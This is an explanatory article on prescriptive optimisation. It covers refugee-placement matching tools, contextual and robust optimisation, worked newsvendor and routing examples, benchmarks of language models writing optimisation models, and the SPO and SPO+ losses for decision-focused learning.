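# Prescriptive optimisation and the risks of acting on predicted outcomes

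## The parts of a system that turns predictions into actions

Prescriptive optimisation means computing an action from a forecast. A prediction model estimates something unknown, such as next week's demand for a product. A decision-maker states a goal and the limits on what is possible, and an algorithm searches the permitted actions for the one that best meets the goal. Retailers use this approach to plan stock, energy traders to bid for electricity a day before delivery, and some governments and charities to help decide where refugees will live. The methods come from two fields that long developed separately: machine learning, which produces forecasts, and operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate limited resources.

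### How refugee placement works

Governments that take in refugees often choose where in the country each family will live, and the choice affects whether the adults find work. Two software tools, GeoMatch and Annie Moore, recommend placements. GeoMatch comes from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford and ETH Zurich, and Swiss officials used it in a trial from January 2020 to June 2023. HIAS, an American resettlement agency, began using Annie Moore in May 2018.

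*Beyond Proxy Variables* (Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern, 2025) explains that both tools have two layers. A prediction layer estimates each person's chance of employment in each location. A matching layer then assigns people to locations to maximise total predicted employment within the locations' capacities. A placement officer accepts or changes the result.

The input to the prediction layer is a set of features, the observed facts about a case. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) lists the features used in the Swiss trial: gender, age at arrival, marital status, the size of the case, date of arrival, nationality and native language. The migration authority picked these from its own register, which has no data on education, past jobs or command of the local language. The features go into a prediction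 model, a rule learned from past data that maps them to a forecast of something unknown. GeoMatch has a separate model for each of Switzerland's 26 cantons, which forecasts the share of the next three years that a person would spend in work if they moved to that canton.

The training data are records of earlier arrivals: their features, where they went and their later employment. Fitting a model to these records requires a loss function, a formula that assigns a number to each forecast error. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses the squared error (y − f(x))², where y is the outcome and f(x) the forecast, so an error of 0.4 counts four times as much as an error of 0.2. The goal is low loss on new cases, but a model that fits the old cases too closely picks up chance patterns in the sample, so training usually adds a penalty for complexity.

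The model in the Annie Moore resettlement system forecasts whether a refugee will have a job within 90 days of arrival, because the US government assesses resettlement agencies on that measure. Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, trained it on people who arrived between 2010 and 2016 and tested it on the arrivals of 2017. They also describe a limitation that more data of this kind would not remove. Each past refugee went to only one place, so the records don't show how the same person would have fared elsewhere. The model has to estimate that from the outcomes of people with similar features who went to those other places.

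The matching layer works with decision variables, the quantities that the decision-maker sets. There is one for every pair of case and place: x<sub>iℓ</sub> equals 1 if case i goes to place ℓ, and 0 otherwise. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, write the problem like this:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \sum_\ell u_{i\ell}\,x_{i\ell} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell x_{i\ell}=1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i s_i\,x_{i\ell}\le c_\ell \text{ for every } \ell$$

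The sum on the left is the objective, the quantity to maximise (or, in other problems, minimise). The score u<sub>iℓ</sub> is the model's prediction of how many people in case i would find work at place ℓ. The two conditions on the right are constraints, which every permitted action must meet. Each case goes to exactly one place, and the number of people sent to place ℓ, counting all s<sub>i</sub> members of the family in case i, cannot exceed its capacity c<sub>ℓ</sub>. A solver is an algorithm that finds the permitted action with the best objective value.

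Each agency's rules shape these formulas. HIAS excludes places that lack, say, a translator or support for single parents. Switzerland distributes cases among cantons roughly by population and also balances several nationality groups separately, so GeoMatch can change who goes where but cannot send more people to the cantons with the most jobs. Annie Moore adds up the forecasts for the members of a family, while the Swiss authority asked for the average over each family's adults. Under the sum, a couple who are both likely to find work count twice as much as one such person living alone, but under the average they count the same.

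A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every case. GeoMatch with its quotas is one policy, and the trial compared it with another, a random draw among the open slots under identical quotas. Officers in the trial made the final decision without knowing which policy had produced the recommendation. Bansak and colleagues report that officers followed the recommendation in about 97 per cent of cases under both policies. Human review therefore changed very few placements, which depended almost entirely on the forecasts and the matching.

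### A small assignment by hand

Suppose three people need a place, three towns have room for one person each, and a model gives these probabilities of employment (the numbers are invented).

| | Harbour | Valley | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Bashir | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Caleb | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Harbour is the best town for all three people but has room for only one. Without that limit, sending everyone there would give 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.45 = 1.55 expected jobs. An obvious way to respect the limit is to take people in order and give each the best town still open. Ana gets Harbour, Bashir gets Valley and Caleb gets Hill, for a total of 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.05.

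There are only six ways to fill the three towns, so a complete check is easy.

| Harbour | Valley | Hill | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bashir | Caleb | 1.05 |
| Ana | Caleb | Bashir | 1.10 |
| Bashir | Ana | Caleb | 1.30 |
| Bashir | Caleb | Ana | 1.15 |
| Caleb | Ana | Bashir | 1.15 |
| Caleb | Bashir | Ana | 0.95 |

The best plan sends Bashir to Harbour, although Ana has the higher chance of work there, because going to Valley instead lowers her chance by only 0.05 but would lower his by 0.30. Real problems have far too many combinations to list. Standard linear programming solves these problems quickly when every case is a single person and the only limit is the number of places. They are much harder in general when families must stay together or several services have limits at once.

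Another way to reach the same plan is to set an amount for each town's slot, called a price, and subtract it from every probability for that town. The price measures what the slot is worth to somebody else. With prices of 0.25 for Harbour, 0.15 for Valley and zero for Hill, Ana's best remaining score is in Valley (0.40), Bashir's is in Harbour (0.25) and Caleb's is on Hill (0.25). These are also their towns in the best overall plan.

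This matters most when cases arrive over a year and the officer must place each one before knowing who comes next. The first version of Annie Moore maximised employment for each weekly batch separately. Ahani and colleagues found that this used up the most desirable places early, partly on people who gained little from them. Their revised version simulates future arrivals to estimate how much each place would be worth to them, then subtracts that value from the placement's score. The officer's screen shows each possible placement in green or red according to the result. In tests on HIAS data from 2014 to 2019, the revised version reached over 98 per cent of the employment that perfect knowledge of the year's arrivals would have allowed, against around 90 per cent for the batch-by-batch method. Both figures were calculated as if the model's employment scores were correct, so they measure the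 quality of the matching but not the quality of the forecasts.

### Where the field came from

Operations research developed around military planning in the Second World War, and its practitioners were recommending actions long before the term "prescriptive analytics" existed. Moesmann and Pedersen (2024), in *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications*, attribute the term to IBM. INFORMS's *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an article giving IBM's view, divides the analysis of business data into three kinds. Descriptive analytics reports what has happened, predictive analytics estimates what will happen, and prescriptive analytics computes good actions "given a complex set of objectives, requirements, and constraints". In 2010, optimisation still took too much computing for high-volume transactions. Of the 104 published applications that Moesmann and Pedersen surveyed, about 77 per cent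 appeared between 2020 and 2024.

The mathematical framework came a few years after the name. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, observed that operations researchers mostly worked with past values of the uncertain quantity, such as demand, and ignored related information such as web searches or reviews. Machine learning researchers used that information to predict demand and then mostly stopped. Their framework joins the two. Let Y be the uncertain quantity, X the features, z the action, Z the set of permitted actions and c(z; Y) the cost of the action once Y is known. The best action for a case with features x is

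$$z^*(x) \in \arg\min_{z \in Z} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,c(z;Y) \mid X = x\,\right].$$

The system chooses the permitted action with the lowest loss, averaged over the values that Y might take in cases with these features. Relying on a single best guess for Y can lead to a poor choice, because the loss may depend on how far Y is from that guess.

Several research communities have studied this problem under different names. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including data-driven optimisation, prescriptive optimisation, predict-then-optimise, decision-focused learning and end-to-end learning. It groups them as contextual optimisation, where "context" means the features, and sorts the methods by how they derive a policy from data. Decision rule optimisation fits a formula that maps features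 directly to an action, without a forecast. Predict-then-optimise fits a prediction model for accuracy, then passes its forecasts to a solver, as both refugee tools do. Decision-focused learning also uses a model and a solver, but trains the model for the quality of the resulting decisions.

### Forecasts the action leaves alone, and forecasts it changes

A shopkeeper can use a forecast, an objective and a solver to decide both how many umbrellas to stock and what to charge, but the two decisions require different knowledge. The stocking decision needs a weather forecast, and the size of the order has no effect on the weather. Setting the price requires a demand forecast that accounts for how demand changes with the price.

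Kleinberg and colleagues separate them with a derivative. Let a be the action, Y the uncertain quantity and u(a, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

$$\frac{du}{da} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the action at a given value of Y, and calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second is the effect that passes through Y, and it requires a causal estimate of how much the action changes Y. For somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the second term is zero. Their opposite example is a policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought. The dance has no value of its own, so the first term is zero and the decision depends on whether dancing causes rain. A price has both effects because it sets the income from each sale and changes the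 number of sales.

An invented example shows what happens when a solver ignores the effect of price on demand. A shop has always charged 10 francs for an umbrella and sold about 100 in a rainy week, so its model forecasts 100. The solver treats that number as fixed, recommends the highest price the shop permits, say 18 francs, and expects takings of 1,800 francs. If demand follows 200 − 10 × price, the shop sells only 20 umbrellas and takes 360 francs, compared with 1,000 at the old price. The model's past accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because it was measured only in weeks at the old price. Bertsimas and Kallus face this difficulty when they extend their method to pricing, because the data contain demand only at the prices the firm charged.

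Analysts can sometimes choose a forecast that keeps the two kinds of problem apart. Kleinberg and colleagues used Medicare records to find patients who would die too soon after a hip or knee replacement to benefit from it. Surgery itself can kill, so the death rate would partly be a result of the decision to operate. They therefore left out deaths in the first month and forecast deaths over the rest of the first year.

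Refugee placement is like setting a price, because the action affects the outcome being predicted. Placement tools are useful only because a person's chance of finding work depends on where they are placed, so a forecast for Switzerland as a whole would not help to choose a canton. The model has to predict what would happen in each of the 26 cantons, although we can only ever observe the outcome in one.

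### Where the process can fail

The forecast can be wrong. GeoMatch's early models were built on data from before the pandemic, and Bansak and colleagues found that for people placed in 2020 and 2021, the model's ranking barely distinguished among the cantons it recommended most often. The ranking became informative again for the 2022 and 2023 cohorts. Missing features cause errors that are harder to notice. Strasser Ceballos and colleagues rebuilt GeoMatch's inputs on German survey data and found that the resulting model more often failed to identify women and people born in Iraq who went on to find work. Adding facts that officials could collect at arrival, such as work experience and whether a person has children, made the forecasts more accurate. The number of arrivals is also hard to forecast. In 2018 the number of refugees reaching HIAS was only 46 per cent of that year's approved capacity,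 and in simulations of that year the revised Annie Moore reserved good places for people who never came.

A correct forecast can still serve a poor objective. Adults in the Swiss control group were employed for 7 per cent of their first year and 22 per cent of their first three years, so a tool aimed at jobs within 90 days would have had very little employment to measure. A total also doesn't show who gains. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two locations, where members of one group have employment scores of 0.70 and 0.40 and members of another have 0.68 and 0.39. The total is 1.09 if the first group gets the better location and 1.08 if the second does, so a solver that maximises the total will favour the first group every time, even though the difference is only 0.01.

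Even when forecasts are right on average, a solver that returns the plan with the highest predicted total tends to pick estimates that are too high. In the small assignment, Ana goes to Valley because her estimated chance of finding a job there is 0.55. If her true chance is 0.25, the plan yields 1.00 expected jobs instead of 1.30, and sending Ana to Hill, Bashir to Harbour and Caleb to Valley would have yielded 1.15. This problem is called the optimiser's curse, or winner's curse, and it is one reason researchers dispute how much the placement tools raise employment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses refugee matching as a case study.

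People and markets may also respond to the action. If a tool sends many people with similar skills to the same town, they may compete for the same few jobs, and a forecast made for each person separately doesn't account for this competition. If a shop changes its price, its rivals may change theirs. Retraining can carry such effects back into the model, because the newest records increasingly describe people who were placed according to the model's own recommendations.

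## Computing the best action from an uncertain forecast

We assume for now that the action does not affect the quantity being forecast, just as ordering umbrellas does not affect the weather. The only difficulty is then that nobody knows the quantity's value in advance. In some problems a solver needs only its average, while in others it needs the whole distribution, meaning every value the quantity might take and how likely each one is.

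### When the mean is enough

Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 50 minutes on the other half. The shortcut averages 35 minutes, so a driver who wants the lowest average time takes the main road. The choice would be the same if the shortcut always took between 34 and 36 minutes, because this driver compares only averages.

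This holds whenever the cost is linear in the unknown quantities. Let z<sub>j</sub> be the amount of activity j in the plan and Y<sub>j</sub> its unknown cost per unit. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j Y_j z_j \,\Big|\, X=x\Big]=\sum_j \mathbb{E}[Y_j \mid X=x]\; z_j .$$

The right-hand side contains only the means, so correct forecasts of them are enough to find the best action. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, lists shortest routes, matching and ranking among the problems with this form. The forecast mean matters only where it changes the choice. If the forecast for the shortcut is anything above 30 minutes, the driver takes the main road. This is one reason to train models on regret instead of accuracy.

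The argument also requires that the decision-maker commits before learning the unknown values. Suppose both roads start at a junction where a sign shows the current time on the shortcut. A driver who reads the sign takes the shortcut on good days and the main road on bad ones, for an average of 25 minutes. Now add a motorway that avoids the junction and takes 28 minutes. A solver given only the mean times compares 28 minutes with 30 and recommends the motorway, although going to the junction and reading the sign is 3 minutes faster on average.

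### The newsvendor problem

The standard example of a nonlinear cost is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders w newspapers in the morning at 2 francs each, before knowing the day's demand D. Every customer who finds no paper left costs the seller 10 francs, and unsold papers are worthless. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the expected cost in francs is

$$2w + 10\int_w^{100}\frac{d-w}{100}\,\mathrm{d}d \;=\; 2w+\frac{(100-w)^2}{20}.$$

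Mean demand is 50. A solver given only this number orders 50 papers and calculates a cost of 100 francs, since a demand of exactly 50 would leave no customer without a paper. The true expected cost is 225 francs, made up of 100 for the papers and 125 for shortages. Ordering 80 papers lowers the expected cost to 180 francs, with 160 for the papers and 20 for shortages.

To see why 80 is best, consider one extra paper. It costs 2 francs for certain and saves 10 francs if demand turns out to exceed the order. The extra paper is therefore worth buying as long as the chance of selling out is above 20 per cent, and that chance falls to 20 per cent at 80 papers. For any unit order cost c and lost-sale cost p, with p greater than c, let F(w) be the probability that demand is at most w. The best order w* balances the two sides:

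$$c = p\,\bigl(1-F(w^*)\bigr) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(w^*)=\frac{p-c}{p}.$$

The best order is a quantile of demand, a level that demand stays below with a given probability. With c = 2 and p = 10, it is the 80th percentile. If papers cost 8 francs each, it is the 20th percentile, so the seller should order 20, although mean demand is still 50. The best order also depends on the spread of demand. If c is 2 and demand lies between 40 and 60, the mean is again 50, but the 80th percentile is 56 and the expected cost falls to 116 francs.

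For a single product, one number is enough, provided the model forecasts the right quantile. This isn't true in general for several products, and Liu describes counterexamples in which no single forecast of the demands leads to the best orders. The reliable approach is then to estimate the distribution of the demands.

Uncertain constraints cause a related problem. If a power company plans to produce exactly the mean demand, and demand is equally likely to be above or below its mean, output falls short half the time. To account for this, the company can put a price on each missing unit, as the newsvendor does with lost sales, or limit how often shortfalls may happen.

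### Learning the distribution from similar cases

Bertsimas and Kallus build the distribution out of past cases. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect past cases, each with its features x<sub>i</sub> and the value y<sub>i</sub> that the uncertain quantity took.
2. Give every past case a weight α<sub>i</sub>(x) according to how closely it resembles the new case x. The weights add up to 1.
3. For each possible action, work out what it would have cost in every past case, and take the weighted average.
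4. Choose the permitted action with the lowest average.

In symbols, with c(z; y) again standing for the cost of action z when the unknown turns out to be y,

$$\hat z(x)\in\arg\min_{z\in Z}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(x)\,c(z;y_i).$$

The simplest weighting gives a weight of 1/k to each of the k past cases most similar to the new one. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of tests on their features, and each past case in the new case's group gets an equal weight. A random forest averages the weights from many trees, each grown on a different random part of the data, so a past case gets a large weight if it often lands in the same group as the new one.

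Take the newspaper seller again, with four past days and invented weights.

| Past day | Demand | Weight for today |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Monday | 30 | 0.4 |
| Quiet Thursday | 50 | 0.3 |
| Local football final | 70 | 0.2 |
| Election result | 100 | 0.1 |

The weighted mean is 51, and ordering 51 papers has a weighted average cost of 189 francs. Ordering 70 has the lowest weighted average cost, 170 francs, of which 140 is for the papers and 30 is for lost sales. A seller who ignored the features would give all four days a weight of 0.25 and order 100 papers, which would cost 200 francs on a day like today.

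Bertsimas and Kallus tested the method on a simulated shipping problem with five warehouses and twelve destinations. As the data grew, the method's costs approached the lowest achievable with those features. Costs levelled off higher for two simpler approaches, one that ignored the features and one that gave the solver a single best guess for each demand. With fewer than about 64 past cases, however, ignoring the features did as well as any other approach. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that their method converges for several kinds of weights, including nearest-neighbour weights, but they have only experimental evidence for trees and forests.

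They also propose a score, the coefficient of prescriptiveness. It compares three average costs on cases not used in training: the method's cost (R<sub>method</sub>), the cost of a plan that ignores the features (R<sub>plain</sub>), and the cost with perfect knowledge of the future (R<sub>perfect</sub>).

$$P = 1-\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{perfect}}}{R_{\text{plain}}-R_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A score of 1 means the method did as well as perfect foresight, 0 means it did no better than ignoring the features, and a negative score means it did worse. If the weights in the table are the true probabilities for days like today, somebody who knew each day's demand would order exactly that many papers, at an average cost of 102 francs. The score for such days is then 1 − (170 − 102)/(200 − 102), or about 0.31. No method could score higher with those features, because they leave most of the uncertainty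 in place. In the shipping simulation, the highest possible score was 0.46. Later researchers have used the score to study energy trading and capacity planning, and *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) optimises a cautious version of it directly.

The main case study in the paper concerns an unnamed distributor of films and other media on disc, which ships about a billion units a year. Shelf space in the shops is the main limit, so a copy of a slow title takes the place of one that might have sold. For each shop and week, the solver chooses the number of copies z<sub>j</sub> of every title j:

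$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\{Y_j, z_j\}\mid X=x\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_j\le K,\; z_j \ge 0.$$

Here Y<sub>j</sub> is demand and K is the shop's capacity. Sales cannot exceed either demand or stock, which makes the objective nonlinear. Bertsimas and Kallus combined four years of company records with film ratings, American box-office takings and local Google searches, giving 91 features. They then replayed 150 weeks, from December 2011 to November 2014, using only the data available before each week. The score averaged 0.88 across just under 20,000 European shops and ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 at the four shops described in detail. At the same four shops, orders based on a single forecast for each title, also from a random forest, scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Both policies had the same data, so most of that difference comes from using the distribution.

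The figure of 0.88 means that the method closed 88 per cent of the gap between the simpler plan and perfect foresight. It does not mean that sales would have risen by 88 per cent, because the rise also depends on the size of that gap. The test also set each shop's capacity at a quarter of its real level. The company had records of sales but not of demand, so when a title sold out, nobody knew how many more copies customers would have bought. Reducing the capacity kept these sell-outs from distorting the score, but it leaves the gain at full capacity unknown.

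Treating sales as demand can also keep a bad decision in place. Suppose the newspaper seller has always ordered 50 papers. The seller sells out on half of all days, and on those days the record shows sales of 50. The 80th percentile of recorded sales is 50, so a solver that treats sales as demand recommends 50 papers again, at 225 francs a day. Bertsimas and Kallus correct for this by moving the weight of past weeks that ended in a sell-out to weeks with higher recorded sales. The correction needs some weeks with enough stock to reveal high demand, so it could not help this seller, who has never stocked more than 50.

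### Protecting a plan against a wrong forecast

The estimated distribution may be wrong because there is little data, conditions have changed or, as Sadana and colleagues note, the model overfits or has the wrong form. The optimiser's curse adds another bias. Planners can partly protect against forecast errors, and the newspaper example shows the trade-off involved.

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. If the seller wants to run out on no more than 5 per cent of days, the order must be at least 95 papers, and the expected cost rises from 180 to 191.25 francs. By the quantile rule, 95 papers would be the best order if each lost sale cost 40 francs, because (40 − 2)/40 = 0.95. A manager who sets a service level therefore implicitly sets a cost for each lost sale. The constraint also depends on the estimated chance of rare, high demand, which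 is often the least reliable part of a forecast.

Robust optimisation leaves probabilities out. The planner chooses an uncertainty set U, a range of values to guard against, and the solver finds the action whose worst cost within that range is lowest:

$$\min_{z\in Z}\;\max_{y\in U}\; c(z;y).$$

If U contains every demand from 0 to 100, the worst case for any order is a demand of 100. Ordering w papers then costs 2w + 10(100 − w) francs, which is lowest at w = 100. The seller therefore orders 100 papers and pays 200 francs every day, whatever the demand.

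Distributionally robust optimisation lies between these approaches. It keeps the estimated distribution but plans for the worst distribution near it. The solver minimises the highest expected cost over a set B of distributions within a chosen distance of the estimate:

$$\min_{z\in Z}\;\max_{Q\in B}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\bigl[c(z;Y)\bigr].$$

Suppose B contains every distribution that can be made by moving up to 5 per cent of the probability in the estimate. The worst one is made by moving 5 per cent from days of low demand to days when demand is 100. This adds 0.05 × 10 × (100 − w) francs to the expected cost and raises the best order from 80 to 85.

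| Rule | Order | Expected cost if the forecast is right | Cost on a day when demand is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 50 | 225 | 600 |
| Minimise expected cost | 80 | 180 | 360 |
| Distributionally robust, 5 per cent | 85 | 181.25 | 320 |
| Chance constraint, 95 per cent | 95 | 191.25 | 240 |
| Robust over 0 to 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

If the forecast is right, the protection costs between 1.25 and 20 francs a day. The distributionally robust order is at the low end of that range, and it saves the same 1.25 francs under the worst distribution in its set, where it costs 188.75 francs against 190 for the order of 80. A larger set would give more protection but cost more, and the planner has to choose its size. None of these plans protects against possibilities the planner left out. If demand reaches 150, even the most cautious order leaves 50 customers without a paper and costs 700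 francs.

### Choosing the objective

A solver optimises the objective it is given, and people often choose one that is easy to measure but only partly matches what they want. Suppose the newspaper seller dislikes waste and asks for the highest average share of papers sold. With demand spread evenly from 0 to 100, that share is 1 − w/200, so it is highest for the smallest order. If the supplier's minimum is 10 papers, the solver orders 10. The seller then sells 95 per cent of them on average and has an expected cost of 425 francs a day. The order of 80, which minimises the expected cost, sells only 60 per cent on average. The solver picks the small order because the objective leaves out the customers who go home without a paper, not because of an error in the forecast or the solver.

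The disc distributor's objective, which counts every unit sold equally whatever its price, was also a choice. Bertsimas and Kallus justify it on the grounds that the company's costs come mainly from producing the content and hardly at all from making and delivering discs. Similarly, Annie Moore's 90-day measure of employment does not count the benefit of a place where a refugee studies the language first and finds better work a year later.

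Choosing constraints involves similar judgements. The seller could still minimise expected cost but limit waste to an average of, say, 25 unsold papers a day. Average waste is w²/200, so the limit permits orders up to about 70 and raises the expected cost from 180 to about 185 francs. The seller can then decide whether the limit is worth the extra cost of about 5 francs.

### Language models that write optimisation models

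Turning a problem described in words into variables, an objective and constraints usually takes an expert. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of users of Gurobi, a commercial solver, in which 81 per cent had advanced degrees. Researchers now test whether large language models can do this work. In the usual test, a language model reads a description and writes code for a solver, and the researchers compare the solver's best value with a reference answer.

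High scores on the easier tests can mislead. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists a best reported result of 97.3 per cent on NL4Opt, which has short problems, but only 31.1 per cent on RetailOpt-190, which has retail problems with several interacting constraints. Eleven experts who checked the test material for Xiao and colleagues also found errors in at least 26.4 per cent of the NL4Opt problems and 54 per cent of those in IndustryOR, a collection of industrial cases. Some problem descriptions had no valid solution, and some reference answers were wrong. After the team removed the faulty problems, GPT-4o with a plain prompt solved 61.2 per cent of the remaining NL4Opt problems and 38.1 per cent of those from IndustryOR.

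The task is harder for larger problems. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 223 models from a public library of practitioner-submitted problems, many with thousands of variables and constraints, each with a description in words written for the benchmark. GPT-5.1 solved 81.8 per cent of NL4Opt but only 39.1 per cent of these larger problems, which was the best result among 14 systems. Smaller language models with special training in optimisation did far worse on the larger problems. One of them scored 87.9 per cent on NL4Opt and 1.4 per cent on the industrial set, which suggests that it had learned the style of the short problems. Among the failures of the general-purpose language models, 48.3 per cent were errors in the optimisation model, such as a missing capacity limit, and 45 per cent were programs that did not run.

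Real requests also leave some requirements implicit. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory manager who wants to fill next week's orders for packaging film with little waste, and adds at the end that the inspection team can check only 200 metres per shift. Production can run at 500 metres per shift, so the inspection limit may determine the whole schedule. Fu and colleagues found that language models left out constraints when the request used business language, and wrote code that did not match the optimisation model they had stated.

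In practice, the numbers needed for an optimisation problem are usually in separate tables, and some have to be forecast. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on problems that required them to find the relevant columns, calculate missing figures or forecast the next period's values. The best average score in any version of the task was 0.77. The score measures closeness to the correct value rather than the share of problems solved, so an answer that is 10 per cent off still earns 0.9. The models' forecasts were often close to the true values, but they failed more often at putting those forecasts into the right constraints. Stronger language models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do now.

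A program that runs may still solve the wrong problem. *ReLoop* (2026) points out that a solver cannot distinguish a correct model from a wrong one that has a solution. The paper's system of checks and repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 72.1 to 100 per cent for the strongest model it tested, but the share of correct answers rose only from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent. Even after repair, more than two-thirds of the programs ran without an error but returned a wrong answer. A user can catch some of these mistakes by changing an input. If a plan fills a warehouse completely and halving the warehouse's capacity leaves the plan unchanged, the capacity limit is probably missing from the model.

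## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. For example, a driver might have to choose between two routes that will take 10 and 12 minutes, using one of two forecasts of those times.

| Forecast for routes 1 and 2 | Squared error | Route chosen | Actual time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11.5, 11) | 3.25 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| (2, 20) | 128 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

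Suppose a driver chooses the faster of two routes according to a travel-time forecast. One forecast is nearly right about both routes but puts them in the wrong order, so the driver loses 2 minutes. Another is far off on both but puts them in the right order, so the driver loses no time. The lost time is the regret, which measures how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best action in hindsight. Decision-focused learning trains the model to lower this regret.

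Forecasts trained this way may be useless for anything else. For example, a driver who plans the morning around a predicted 2-minute trip will be late. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) suggest training on a mixture of regret and squared error to avoid such forecasts.

### When the best fit gives the wrong decision

Correct forecasts of the average costs are enough to find the best route, so accuracy and low regret conflict mainly when the model is too simple to match the true pattern everywhere. In an invented example, the main road always takes 30 minutes, the time on a shortcut depends on rain, and the model can only fit a straight line to the data.

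| Rain (mm) | Actual time on shortcut | Best-fitting line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 22 | 25.8 | 15 |
| 2 | 26 | 38.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 50.6 | 35 |

The best-fitting line has a total squared error of about 295. At 2 mm of rain it forecasts 38.2 minutes, so the driver takes the main road and loses 4 minutes. The other line has a squared error of 900 but leads the driver to the right decision every time, because its forecasts are always on the correct side of 30 minutes. The very slow day at 3 mm pulls the best-fitting line too high at 2 mm, although the driver would avoid the shortcut on that day under either line.

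Liu concludes from a similar example that the most useful data to collect are observations near the point where the best choice changes, because observations far from it mostly improve forecasts that already lead to the right choice. Here, data from a few more days with 2 to 3 mm of rain would help more than data from many dry days.

### The SPO loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas turned regret into a loss function, which they call the SPO loss after the title of their paper. Let y be the list of true costs, ŷ the forecast of those costs, and z*(ŷ) the action that the solver picks when it treats the forecast as true. Then

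$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat y, y) = y\cdot z^*(\hat y) - y\cdot z^*(y).$$

Taking route 1 is the action (1, 0) and taking route 2 is (0, 1). With the forecast (11.5, 11), the first term is 12 and the second is 10.

The definition also needs a rule for ties. If a model were scored on the best of the tied actions, it could forecast zero for every cost, make all actions tie, and get a perfect score. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore score it on the worst of the tied actions.

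Many prediction models are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter shifted slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails with the SPO loss. Changing the forecast from (11.5, 11) to (11.4, 11) leaves the driver on route 2 and the regret at 2. The regret doesn't change until the first forecast falls below the second, when it drops straight to 0. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero everywhere except at the tie, where it does not exist, so it gives no direction in which to move the parameters. The same happens in any problem where the solver chooses from a finite list of actions, or from the corners of a region with flat sides, as in linear programming.

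### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas get around this with a substitute called SPO+, which is never lower than the regret and has a useful slope. Let Z be the set of permitted actions, Z*(ŷ) the actions that tie for best under the forecast, and v(y) the lowest possible cost when the costs are y. Every action in Z*(ŷ) has the same forecast cost, v(ŷ). Subtracting α times that cost and adding it back changes nothing, whatever the number α, so

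$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat y,y)=\max_{z\in Z^*(\hat y)}\{y\cdot z-\alpha\,\hat y\cdot z\}+\alpha\,v(\hat y)-v(y).$$

Three steps lead from here to SPO+, and each can only raise the value or leave it unchanged.

1. Take the maximum over all permitted actions instead of only the tied ones. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that this step loses nothing if α is chosen as well as possible.
2. Fix α at 2. A different fixed value would have the same effect as rescaling the forecasts.
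3. Replace v(ŷ), the lowest forecast cost of any action, with ŷ·z*(y), the forecast cost of the action that is truly best.

The result is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat y,y)=\max_{z\in Z}\{(y-2\hat y)\cdot z\}+2\,\hat y\cdot z^*(y)-v(y).$$

For the forecast (11.5, 11), y − 2ŷ is (−13, −10), so the maximum is −10. Adding 2 × 11.5 and subtracting 10 gives an SPO+ loss of 3. The first two steps leave the regret of 2 unchanged here, and the third adds 1. For the forecast (2, 20), y − 2ŷ is (6, −28), so the maximum is 6 and the loss is 6 + 4 − 10 = 0.

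With these two routes, the formula simplifies to the larger of 0 and 2 − 2(ŷ<sub>2</sub> − ŷ<sub>1</sub>). The loss falls as the forecast for route 2 rises relative to route 1, and reaches zero once the forecast gap is 1 minute, half the true gap. A forecast of (10.9, 11) picks the right route but still has a loss of 1.8, because a small error could reverse the order. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that when the decision is which of two classes a case belongs to, SPO+ is the hinge loss, a standard loss function for classification.

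SPO+ has corners where the slope changes suddenly, so training uses a subgradient, which plays the role of the gradient at such points. One subgradient is

$$2\,\bigl[z^*(y)-z^*(2\hat y-y)\bigr].$$

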